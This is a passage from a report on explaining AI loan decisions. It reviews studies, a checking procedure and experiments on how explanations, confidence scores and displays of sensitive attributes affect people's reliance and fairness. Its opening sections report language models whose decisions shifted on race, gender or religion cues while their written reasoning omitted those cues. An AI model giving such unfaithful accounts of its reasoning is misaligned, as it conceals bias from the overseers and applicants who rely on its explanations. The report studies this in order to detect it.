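*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a newer design, in which researchers insert the cue into the model's reasoning. The cue tells the model to leave out something that belongs in the answer, such as Einstein, and gives a reason. The reason may be mild (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name) or alarming (he is human, and the model hates humans). The researchers can then check whether the model acknowledges the reason they inserted.

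A bank is more concerned about cues that occur in real applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. All the prompts included a warning against discrimination. With short prompts, the models treated the two résumés in each pair almost alike. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

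Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for mentions of race or gender, first by keyword and then with another language model, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the demographic cue for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never acknowledged the cue. Some of those decisions might have changed anyway, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt, but random changes would not have produced a consistent gap. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on problems that a model can't solve without it. Résumé screening doesn't require reasoning in this way, because almost any résumé contains reasonable grounds for either decision.

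They also tested a proxy much like the one in the loan example. They took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Because the colleges differ in more than race, the researchers used separate data to find patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race, then neutralised those patterns. The gap shrank considerably, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to the colleges' reputations.

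*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such factors. A language model reads a sample of applications and proposes details that might affect the decision. The system then produces versions of each application with and without each detail. It reports details that shift decisions in one direction more than chance would and that the tested model cites in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The study covered seven models and three tasks. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said they belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and an acceptable risk in the other.

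In the hiring task, however, six of the seven models cited Spanish fluency in their reasoning too often for it to count as hidden. The exception, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish fluency by 4 points but seldom cited it. A written justification may therefore disclose one factor and omit another, and a reader can't tell from the text whether it has left anything out.

### A checking procedure

The following checks apply to a loan model, but most would work on any model that someone can query. Each has gaps, and the later checks cover some of the gaps in the earlier ones.

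1. **Turn the explanation into a claim that a test could contradict.** "College mattered" is too vague. "With a different college and the same income and debt, the model would have approved this applicant" is testable. For SHAP, the claim has to include the version and the comparison group. A claim can pass every test and still leave out something more important.
2. **Run the tool again.** Use new random samples and another reasonable comparison group. If the leading inputs change places, the explanation is too unstable to show to officers. Stable results are weaker evidence, since a tool can make the same error every time.
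3. **Measure fidelity on new cases.** Low fidelity is a good reason to reject a simple model offered as an explanation. High fidelity can't distinguish between inputs that nearly always agree.
4. **Change one input and hold the others fixed.** This separates inputs that usually agree, but it can miss combinations. In the two-input example, an applicant with low income and high debt has a 30% chance of repaying. Reducing the debt alone leaves it at 30%, as if the model ignored debt, but reducing it and raising income gives 90%, compared with 50% for raising income alone. So the checker should also change inputs in pairs, and should note which of the invented applicants could exist.
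5. **Compare the inputs with records of sensitive attributes.** This can catch a proxy like the women's college, but comparing inputs one at a time can miss a proxy formed by several together.
6. **Test written reasoning with paired files.** The prompts should match those used at work, because asking for reasoning can itself change the decisions. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, a racial gap of 6 to 9 points disappeared when models had to give reasons first. Running some files twice without changes shows how often decisions vary by themselves. If they differ in 10% of pairs, the bank needs about 570 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.7 points. The test covers only the cues that someone thought to vary, and it can't show whether the cue decided any particular case.
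7. **Repeat the checks when the model changes.** Retraining can alter which of two correlated inputs a model uses, and a supplier may update a language model without telling the bank. Rerunning a fixed set of files every week would catch many such changes, but not one that affects only kinds of application missing from the set.

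## How explanations change people's reliance

An explanation can pass all these checks without improving the loan officer's decisions. A true account of how the model reached a bad recommendation may be just as convincing as one for a good recommendation. Since 2020, researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Several also tested showing people simpler information, such as the model's confidence.

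### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people recruited online to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. They answered first and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Some also saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people. Those who saw scores switched to the model more often when the score was above 80%, while those who didn't switched at about the same rate regardless of the model's confidence. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its prediction.

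However, accuracy did not improve. The cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, and the model still did better on them than people did. Knowing when to doubt a model improves accuracy only if people can get a better answer some other way.

In a second experiment, nine people saw bar charts of SHAP values instead of confidence scores. The researchers had hoped that uncertain predictions would have no long bars, which would make people cautious. But the participants switched to the model's prediction at about the same rate at every level of confidence, much like people who saw only the prediction. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

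Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations helped people answer the law school admission questions mentioned earlier and judge whether reviews were positive or negative. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

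The same year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some used "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. However, they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

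Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain by checking. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easier to check. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, someone can trace a suggested route through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the inputs that lowered a credit score doesn't allow this kind of check, because even an accurate list doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld think most tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever the explanation.

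### Three ways an explanation can affect decisions

An explanation may make a model seem competent, so that people accept its advice more readily without examining what the explanation says. It may also make an answer easier to check. Or it may help people spot errors, as when a loan officer reads that the model counted a debt the applicant has already repaid. These mechanisms can operate at the same time, but they predict different results.

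| What the explanation does | Switching to right advice | Switching to wrong advice | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals competence | Rises | Rises by a similar amount | Use an explanation with no information; the effect should remain |
| Saves checking effort | Rises | Falls | Make the explanation as hard to follow as the task; the effect should disappear |
| Reveals errors | Rises if the explanation looks sound | Falls if it exposes a fault | Include errors that leave no trace in the explanation; people should miss them |

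Bansal and colleagues' results fit the idea that explanations act as a cue that the AI is competent, and the maze studies fit the idea that explanations save people effort. Zhang and colleagues' results with SHAP charts don't fit any of the three accounts well, since even a competence cue should have made people switch to the AI's prediction more often.

A competence cue can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad, so it is easy to mistake for an explanation that does help. In the earlier example, the officers who used the model's advice disagreed with it in 340 cases, and the model was right in 200 of those. If an impressive explanation made them switch to the model's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether or not the advice was right, they would gain 20 right decisions and lose 14, a net gain of six.

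### Explanations as a cue of competence

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered before and after seeing a model's advice, which came with SHAP values for about half of them. The model was normally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until its advice was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice did more harm than good.

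People who saw SHAP values rated the model as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either belief followed wrong advice more often. Among people with similar views on competence and responsibility, those who found the model more transparent followed wrong advice less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise advice but also makes them defer to the model, and that deference had the larger effect in their experiment.

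The experiment shows that SHAP values made the model seem more transparent, but not that they made decisions worse. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was only about 0.1, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured participants' beliefs about the model with a questionnaire after the task, so relying on the model may have shaped those beliefs. Someone who had often switched to the model's answer might have called it competent to justify switching.

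A more direct test is to give people explanations with no content. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted these placebos about as much as real explanations. We would expect this if people take an explanation as a sign of competence, though the finding is about trust, not whether people followed wrong advice.

### Explanations that people can check

Trivia questions give people a better chance to check an answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI systems. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, before giving a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, compared with 59% for an AI teammate picked at random and 82% for the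 teams' final answers.

For one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team answered nitrogen. One AI teammate's answer was carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other's was nitrogen, with 87%. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the correct answer is element 7, nitrogen. A player who knows those two numbers can check the answer in seconds. The team would have lost the points if it had followed the more confident system.

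People switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. This is a correlation, and systems that cite clues may be better in other ways too. Gor and colleagues also compared 57 features of the explanations. Teams favoured explanations that contained quotations or shared words with the question, but understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were better signs that an answer was right. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both teams' preferences and correct answers. So people responded to the content of explanations, but partly to features that a language model can easily produce for a wrong answer.

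Explanations were seldom the reason players revised their answers. A researcher who watched the recordings attributed 4.4% of revised answers to explanations, 35% to the players' own knowledge and 55% to agreement between AI systems. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases.

On another type of question, AI teammates could answer without the team seeing their answer first, and the team could only decide whether to mute them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, though they chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time. Teams based these decisions on watching the AI teammates succeed and fail. They also got much better at picking the right AI answer when their two AI teammates disagreed. Players hear the correct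 answer within minutes, so a loan officer, who doesn't get such quick feedback, would find this harder to learn.

### Confidence scores

An accurate confidence score shows how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, though not how the model works. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when the score is inaccurate. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice had a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, right answers had high confidence and wrong ones low. On seven the labels were reversed, and the other five had medium confidence.

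Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with matching labels and by 2 points after advice with mismatched ones. Fregosi and colleagues report people's switching as odds, which convert to roughly these rates:

| Label | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 65% | 32% |
| Low confidence | 14% | 12% |

With matching labels, people corrected 65% of their wrong answers and gave up 12% of their right ones. With mismatched labels, they corrected only 14% and gave up 32%. They had some ability to recognise bad advice with high confidence labels, but almost none to recognise good advice with low confidence labels. Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. No group saw the advice without labels, so the experiment can't show how much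 accurate labels add to the advice alone.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 108 people answered questions about planning meals for diabetes. With advice alone, people corrected 42% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up 46% of their right answers when it was wrong, so they could not tell good advice from bad. Six groups of 18 then each received a different aid. Accuracy improved significantly for the group that saw confidence levels, but not for the group that answered AI-written questions meant to make them reflect. Other aids may have had effects that groups this small could not reveal.

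When a team in the trivia tournaments disagreed with its AI teammates, confidence scores were close to useless for deciding who was right, a problem that average accuracy can hide. One reason is that the systems measured confidence differently, so one system's 93% didn't mean the same as another's.

A model with accurate confidence scores can still mislead people when they disagree with it. Suppose a bank's model reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 files and is right on 900. Officers agree with it on 880 files, and it is right on 860 of those. On the 120 files where they disagree, it is right on only 40, or 33%.

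| | Files | Model right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer agrees | 880 | 860 | 98% |
| Officer disagrees | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A bank officer who disagrees with the model and takes its score of "90%" as the chance that the model is right will usually give up a correct judgement. Before showing scores to its officers, the bank should test the scores on cases where officers disagree with the model.

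### Asking people to answer first

Buçinca and colleagues' results suggested that people who commit to an answer before seeing the advice are harder to mislead. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university office and predict which students would drop out. Half answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and the other half saw it immediately. About half of each group also saw an explanation that listed three facts about the student supporting the prediction.

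Answering first significantly increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6. Explanations made no significant difference to overreliance, but they were associated with higher reported trust among people who answered first and slightly lower trust among those who did not. A designer who looked only at trust ratings could therefore draw opposite conclusions about explanations from the two set-ups.

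Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The study's limits could explain why it conflicts with earlier work. Only four of the 15 predictions were wrong, participants earned £3 regardless of performance, and the simulated explanations supported the prediction even when it was wrong, so they could not expose a mistake. The conflict could also arise because Buçinca and colleagues pooled designs that made people wait or ask for advice with the one that made them answer first. In another study that Spillner and colleagues describe, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. The effect seems to vary with the task and the people, so a bank considering this design should test it on its own officers.

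### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

In most of these experiments, everyone in a group saw the same kind of explanation on every case. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason varied the kind of explanation with each person's current trust. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Each participant answered 30 questions with help from a simulated AI. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

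Trust affected how people treated the next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers tried to counteract both tendencies. When someone's trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave three or four sentences in support of its answer. In these cases, this reduced underreliance by 13–31%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. In these cases, this reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less and sometimes did harm. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate.

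Part of the benefit of explanations may come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance at high trust even without an explanation. Delay is a less likely reason for the benefit at low trust, because a 10-second message saying "AI is thinking" did not reduce underreliance. But that message came before the advice, so it gave people no extra time to consider the advice.

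Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, which generated ten lines of reasoning for each science question. The majority answer became its advice. When people's trust was high, they were also warned with a line of reasoning that had led to the other answer, if there was one. The warning was informative because it appeared only when the ten lines disagreed.

| When trust was low or high | Usual advice | Adapted to trust |
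|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Underreliance plus overreliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Switching to right advice minus switching to wrong advice | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |

The last row is 100 minus the row above it. The gap nearly doubled, so people did not just become more or less likely to accept advice. But what people saw early on could affect their later trust, so the low-trust and high-trust cases in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people.

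A bank would have trouble copying this design because its officers don't learn the right answer after each case and may not want to rate their trust 30 times a day. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour and the AI's record, but none of their five methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

### Whether explanations can calibrate trust

Afroogh and colleagues list the idea that explanations can calibrate trust among the false assumptions of explainable AI. They cite findings that people treat explanations as "a general signal of competence" without judging what each one contains. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model's advice and explanations together lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not protect the clinicians from the biased advice, though this figure doesn't show whether they added to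 the harm. To calibrate trust, Afroogh and colleagues propose having users check the advice, for example by asking them why it might be wrong.

The maze studies and *Adjust for Trust* are strong evidence that explanations can help. Reasons why an answer might be wrong are a kind of explanation, and they reduced overreliance when people trusted the AI too much. They also resemble the question Afroogh and colleagues want users to consider.

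But most of these positive results come from explanations that tell people about the task rather than about how the model works. A route through a maze, for example, is evidence about the maze. In the main experiments of *Adjust for Trust*, the computer chose the AI's answers partly at random, and GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each possible answer. These arguments helped people think about the question, but they could not be faithful accounts of how the AI had reached its answer, because it had not reasoned at all. The clues cited in the trivia tournaments may have helped in the same way.

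The results for explanations that do describe the model are much weaker. SHAP values did not improve decisions in Zhang and colleagues' small experiment or in the car-price experiment, and highlighted words helped only a little in the hotel-review experiment. On present evidence, Afroogh and colleagues are largely right about lists of influential inputs but wrong about explanations that give people evidence or arguments they can judge for themselves.

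A faithful explanation still matters when the officer needs to know what information the model used, for example to check whether it used gender. But it helps the officer judge whether a particular recommendation is correct mainly when the model's mistake is visible in the explanation and the officer knows enough to notice it.

### What to show, and signs that it is failing

The choice depends on what officers can check, what they know that the model doesn't, and which mistakes they make now.

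| Situation | What to show | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Officers can check the advice against the file | The exact entries it depends on, with links to them | Officers accept advice that cites an entry the researchers have falsified |
| The model's confidence is accurate even when officers disagree with it | A confidence score | Officers follow high scores, but the model is often wrong in those disagreements |
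| Officers know relevant facts that the model lacks | The inputs it used and what it didn't consider | Officers follow more right advice and more wrong advice |
| Officers accept almost everything | A pause, or reasons the advice may be wrong | They reject more right advice, or click through without reading |
| Officers reject too much good advice | Supporting reasons and the model's record on similar cases | They start accepting wrong advice too |
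| Officers can't check the advice and know nothing the model doesn't | The model's record, without an explanation of each case | Officers are wrong more often than the model when they override it |

Nobody can verify on the day of a loan application that the applicant will repay, but loan officers can check parts of a model's recommendation, such as whether it used the correct income or counted the same debt twice. A display that points them to those entries is likely to help more than a chart showing how much each input contributed.

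The bank should test each explanation display against the same advice shown alone. Suppose officers who see only the recommendation switch to correct advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, and adding an explanation raises those rates to 55% and 40%. Officers may say they like the explanation and trust the model more, but the gap between the two rates has fallen from 20 points to 15. They have become worse at telling when the model is wrong, so the bank should change or remove the explanation.

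## Explanations that show sensitive attributes

An explanation can be useful to the loan officer even if it doesn't help predict who will repay. If it shows that the model deducts points from women, it gives the officer a reason to trust the model less, which an accuracy figure would not. This is probably the strongest case for explanations that list a model's inputs, because the officer is asking about the model itself.

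An officer who calls the model unfair could be objecting to its procedure or its outcomes. Procedural fairness concerns how the model reaches a decision, including which inputs it uses. Outcome fairness, also called distributive fairness, concerns who gets the loans and who bears the mistakes. An explanation that lists gender is evidence about procedure. Whether it also makes outcomes fairer depends on what the officer does after reading it, which researchers measured in two experiments published in 2024.

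### Gendered words in short biographies

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to judge whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Recruiters who search for candidates online face a similar task, and a professor they mistake for a teacher may never hear about a suitable job. Every participant read the same 14 biographies, each with a model's recommendation. A third saw only the recommendation. The others also saw highlights, produced with LIME, on the words that had most influenced it.

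The highlights came from two models. One could use only words related to the jobs, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other could use only words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband" and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so all participants got the same advice and only the explanations differed. Both models were simple enough for the highlights to accurately reflect how they made their predictions.

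The advice was right on eight of the 14 biographies. All six errors followed the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. The advice labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants earned 5 pence for each correct answer.

| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
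| Perceived fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors labelled as teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). People who saw gendered words thought the model much less fair, and they overrode it more often than people who saw job-related words. Those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But they overrode more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, in about the same proportion. The link between ratings and overrides is only a correlation. Participants rated the model after finishing the task, so some may have given it a low rating because they had often disagreed with it.

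The gender gap halved without any gain in accuracy because participants made fewer errors of one kind and more of another. Each participant saw six women whom the model had labelled as teachers, three of whom were actually professors. Someone who overrides two of the six at random will, on average, correct one mistake and make a new one. Their accuracy stays the same, but they mislabel fewer women professors as teachers and more women teachers as professors. The gendered words gave participants a reason to doubt the model's advice about women, but didn't show which women it had mislabelled.

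Job-related highlights had the opposite effect. People corrected fewer of the model's mistakes about male teachers, and the gender gaps widened. The highlights were accurate, and both models made the same stereotyped mistakes. So an accurate explanation can make a biased recommendation more persuasive if it lists only inputs that seem legitimate.

Even without highlights, participants' decisions were far more equal than the model's. The model mislabelled three of the four women professors as teachers and none of the three men, a gap of 75 percentage points. Participants cut that gap to 19.3 points by using their own judgement. The further fall to 9.7 points with highlights also depended on the model making these errors about women rather than men. If it had mislabelled women and men professors equally often, the same suspicion of its advice about women could have created a gap.

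### Gender and women's colleges in loan decisions

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used a design much closer to the bank's situation. They asked 350 people to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The applicants' details came from real loans on the lending website Prosper, but the researchers assigned each applicant a gender so that 40% of women and 60% of men had repaid on time. For some participants, the model used gender and the screen displayed it. For others, the model used the applicant's college, which might be a women's college, and the screen did not show gender.

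Each participant judged ten applicants, rated the model's fairness, read a disclosure about its bias and judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, the same 40% and 60% as in the bank example. Some participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

Everyone learned from the disclosure that the model had accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold. In the college version, some participants also learned which colleges women mostly attend. The rest got a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies.

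The table shows how each addition changed "Rating" and "Ratio". "Rating" is how strongly participants agreed, from 1 to 5, that the model was fair across genders. "Ratio" is the participants' own acceptance rate for women divided by their rate for men. Bold marks statistically significant changes.

| What changed | Gender: rating | Gender: ratio | College: rating | College: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
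| Explanations added | **−0.89** | **−0.13** | +0.11 | **−0.10** |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, no explanations | – | – | **−0.42** | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | **−0.43** | **+0.10** |
| Bias and college link disclosed, with explanations | – | – | **−0.66** | **+0.16** |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | **−1.01** | +0.01 | **−0.27** | −0.03 |
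| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | – | – | **−0.46** | +0.03 |

Explanations exposed the direct bias, and people rated the model much less fair when the chart had a bar for gender. They didn't notice a problem when the bar was for the college. In both versions, though, explanations made decisions less equal. People accepted women 13 percentage points less often in the gender version and 7 points less often in the college version, while their acceptance of men barely changed.

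Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Some took the bar for a women's college as a sign of the college's quality, and one wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". In the gender version, many people said they were ignoring gender, but some of them still agreed with a refusal because of the other negative bars. Even after the disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

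For people who had the charts, the disclosures helped most with the college proxy. Participants who learned about both the bias and the colleges accepted women 10 percentage points more often than before, and their ratio rose by 0.16. But they had started from the lower level that the charts had produced, and their decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had seen neither charts nor disclosures. On this evidence, a bank that wanted only to equalise approvals would have no reason to introduce the charts, but if it already used them, it should add the disclosures.

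The experiment may also overstate the effect of disclosure. The disclosure text told participants that decision makers should follow the 80% rule, so some may have been obeying an instruction. Every group read some disclosure before the second set of applicants, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of practice.

The explanations also made people slightly more accurate, by 4 points in the gender version and 2 in the college version. Because the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often, agreeing with a model that marked women down tended to count as correct. So whether the explanations made decisions worse depends on whether the goal is to predict these outcomes or to accept women and men at similar rates.

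Showing people that a model used gender had opposite effects in the two experiments. Their decisions moved against the stereotype in the biographies experiment but towards the model's bias in the loan experiment. One possible reason is that the gendered model in the first experiment had only gendered words to highlight, so nothing else on the screen supported its advice. The loan charts also showed the loan amount and the applicant's occupation, so someone who discounted gender could still find reasons to refuse. Most real models mix inputs in this way, which makes the loan experiment the better guide for a bank. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on rental housing, in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they stopped receiving the model's predictions.

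*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. In the study, 48 people made mock parole decisions in three ways: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The average gap between their accuracy on Black and White candidates was 27 points alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with both.

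However, the experiment is poor evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who treated both groups identically and was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but chance alone could produce most or all of the improvement they found.

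### Why ignoring gender doesn't guarantee fair outcomes

The drop in fairness ratings when an explanation shows gender fits the common idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use sensitive attributes. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. However, a model can produce unfair outcomes without using sensitive attributes, and using them doesn't necessarily make its outcomes unfair.

A model with no input for gender can still produce unfair outcomes. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men would repay a loan. The model approves only these applicants, but refuses any who attended a women's college. If 18 of the 60 women did, it approves 42 women and 60 men, so it wrongly refuses 30% of the creditworthy women and none of the creditworthy men.

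A model that uses gender can also produce fairer outcomes than one that doesn't. Suppose a bank is considering 100 women and 100 men who meet its income requirement. It approves a type of applicant if at least 70% of them repay. Some applicants have a gap in their employment, which is usually parental leave for women and more often a sign of financial trouble for men.

| | Women who would repay | Men who would repay |
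|---|---|---|
| No employment gap | 48 of 60 | 64 of 80 |
| Employment gap | 32 of 40 | 4 of 20 |

A model that ignores gender can learn only that 36 of the 60 applicants with a gap (60%) would repay, so it refuses them all. This means it refuses 32 of the 80 creditworthy women (40%) and four of the 68 creditworthy men (6%). A model that uses gender approves the women with a gap, because 80% of them would repay, and refuses the men with a gap. The only creditworthy applicants it refuses are the same four men.

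Gender would appear in explanations of the second model but not of the first. An officer who trusted only models whose explanations never mention gender would choose the first model, which is worse for women and no better for men. Schoeffer and colleagues cite real cases in which using sensitive attributes left women or Black people better off. They also cite studies in which people objected less to using such attributes after learning that the attributes made a model more accurate or made its errors more equal across groups.

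### Whether using gender is wrong in itself

A man with an employment gap could still object to the model that uses gender, because it would have approved a woman with exactly the same file. The bank could answer that the other model would have refused him too, but his complaint is that the bank judged him by his sex. More equal error rates for women and men don't address that complaint either.

Equal outcomes can also hide this kind of wrong. Suppose one branch of a bank refuses loans to ten women because they are women, and another refuses loans to ten men because they are men. If the bank otherwise treats everyone alike and has as many female as male applicants, the overall approval rates are equal and the selection-rate ratio is 1. Comparing these rates would not reveal the discrimination, but a faithful explanation of any of the 20 refusals would.

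The law also regulates procedure. As Goyal and colleagues note, US law forbids lenders to consider gender when they decide on loans, so an American bank could not use the second model however much it helped women. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) compare US and EU discrimination law in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. US law prohibits "disparate treatment", which requires an intention to discriminate, and they think most cases of algorithmic discrimination would not meet that requirement. EU law prohibits "direct discrimination", which depends on the grounds for a decision, so it could cover more of these cases. They think an algorithm that openly favoured marginalised groups would probably be illegal in the United States, though possibly defensible in the EU.

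Since July 2026, the federal credit regulation has no longer included the effects test. Evidence that a lender used gender may matter more now, because a complaint that the model used gender directly does not depend on that test.

These arguments show that someone at the bank needs to know whether the model uses gender, but not that the loan officer should learn it from a chart while deciding on a file. In the loan experiment, people who saw the gender bar recognised the bias and then accepted fewer women. A compliance officer who can withdraw the model is better placed to act on the information. The officer would also want stronger evidence than an explanation, since the explanation in the bail study left out race and so led law students to trust a model that used it.

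### What people count as fair

Even people who understand that a model uses race may not agree that this makes it unfair. Lima and colleagues asked 1,193 US residents about an algorithm that helped with hiring or bail decisions. In different versions, it treated all groups equally, favoured historically marginalised groups or favoured historically privileged ones. People across the political spectrum approved of equal treatment and gave poor ratings to the version that favoured privileged groups.

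Participants disagreed about algorithms that favour marginalised groups. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported such an algorithm more. In bail decisions, White participants rated it less favourably than others did. Telling people about past and continuing discrimination made no significant difference. An explanation showing that race had raised an applicant's score might therefore reduce one officer's trust in a model but not another's, even if both understood the explanation correctly.

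People's views also depend on what they think causes a gap. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed 85 people, most of them with some technical background, about a system for detecting cancer. In a typical question, a model trained only on patients of race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three systems trained on both groups:

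- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
- 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B

When the separate models differed like this, participants on average rated the unequal system fairest. Its lead was clear over the system with 83% for both groups, but less certain over the one with 88% for both. The preference is still strange, because 88% for both would help patients of race B without harming those of race A. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a baseline and took the difference between them as a sign that the task was harder for one group. The researchers excluded incomplete and inconsistent answers, which left only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey, so the results may not hold more widely. But they suggest that background information can make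 an unequal system seem fair without improving it for anyone.

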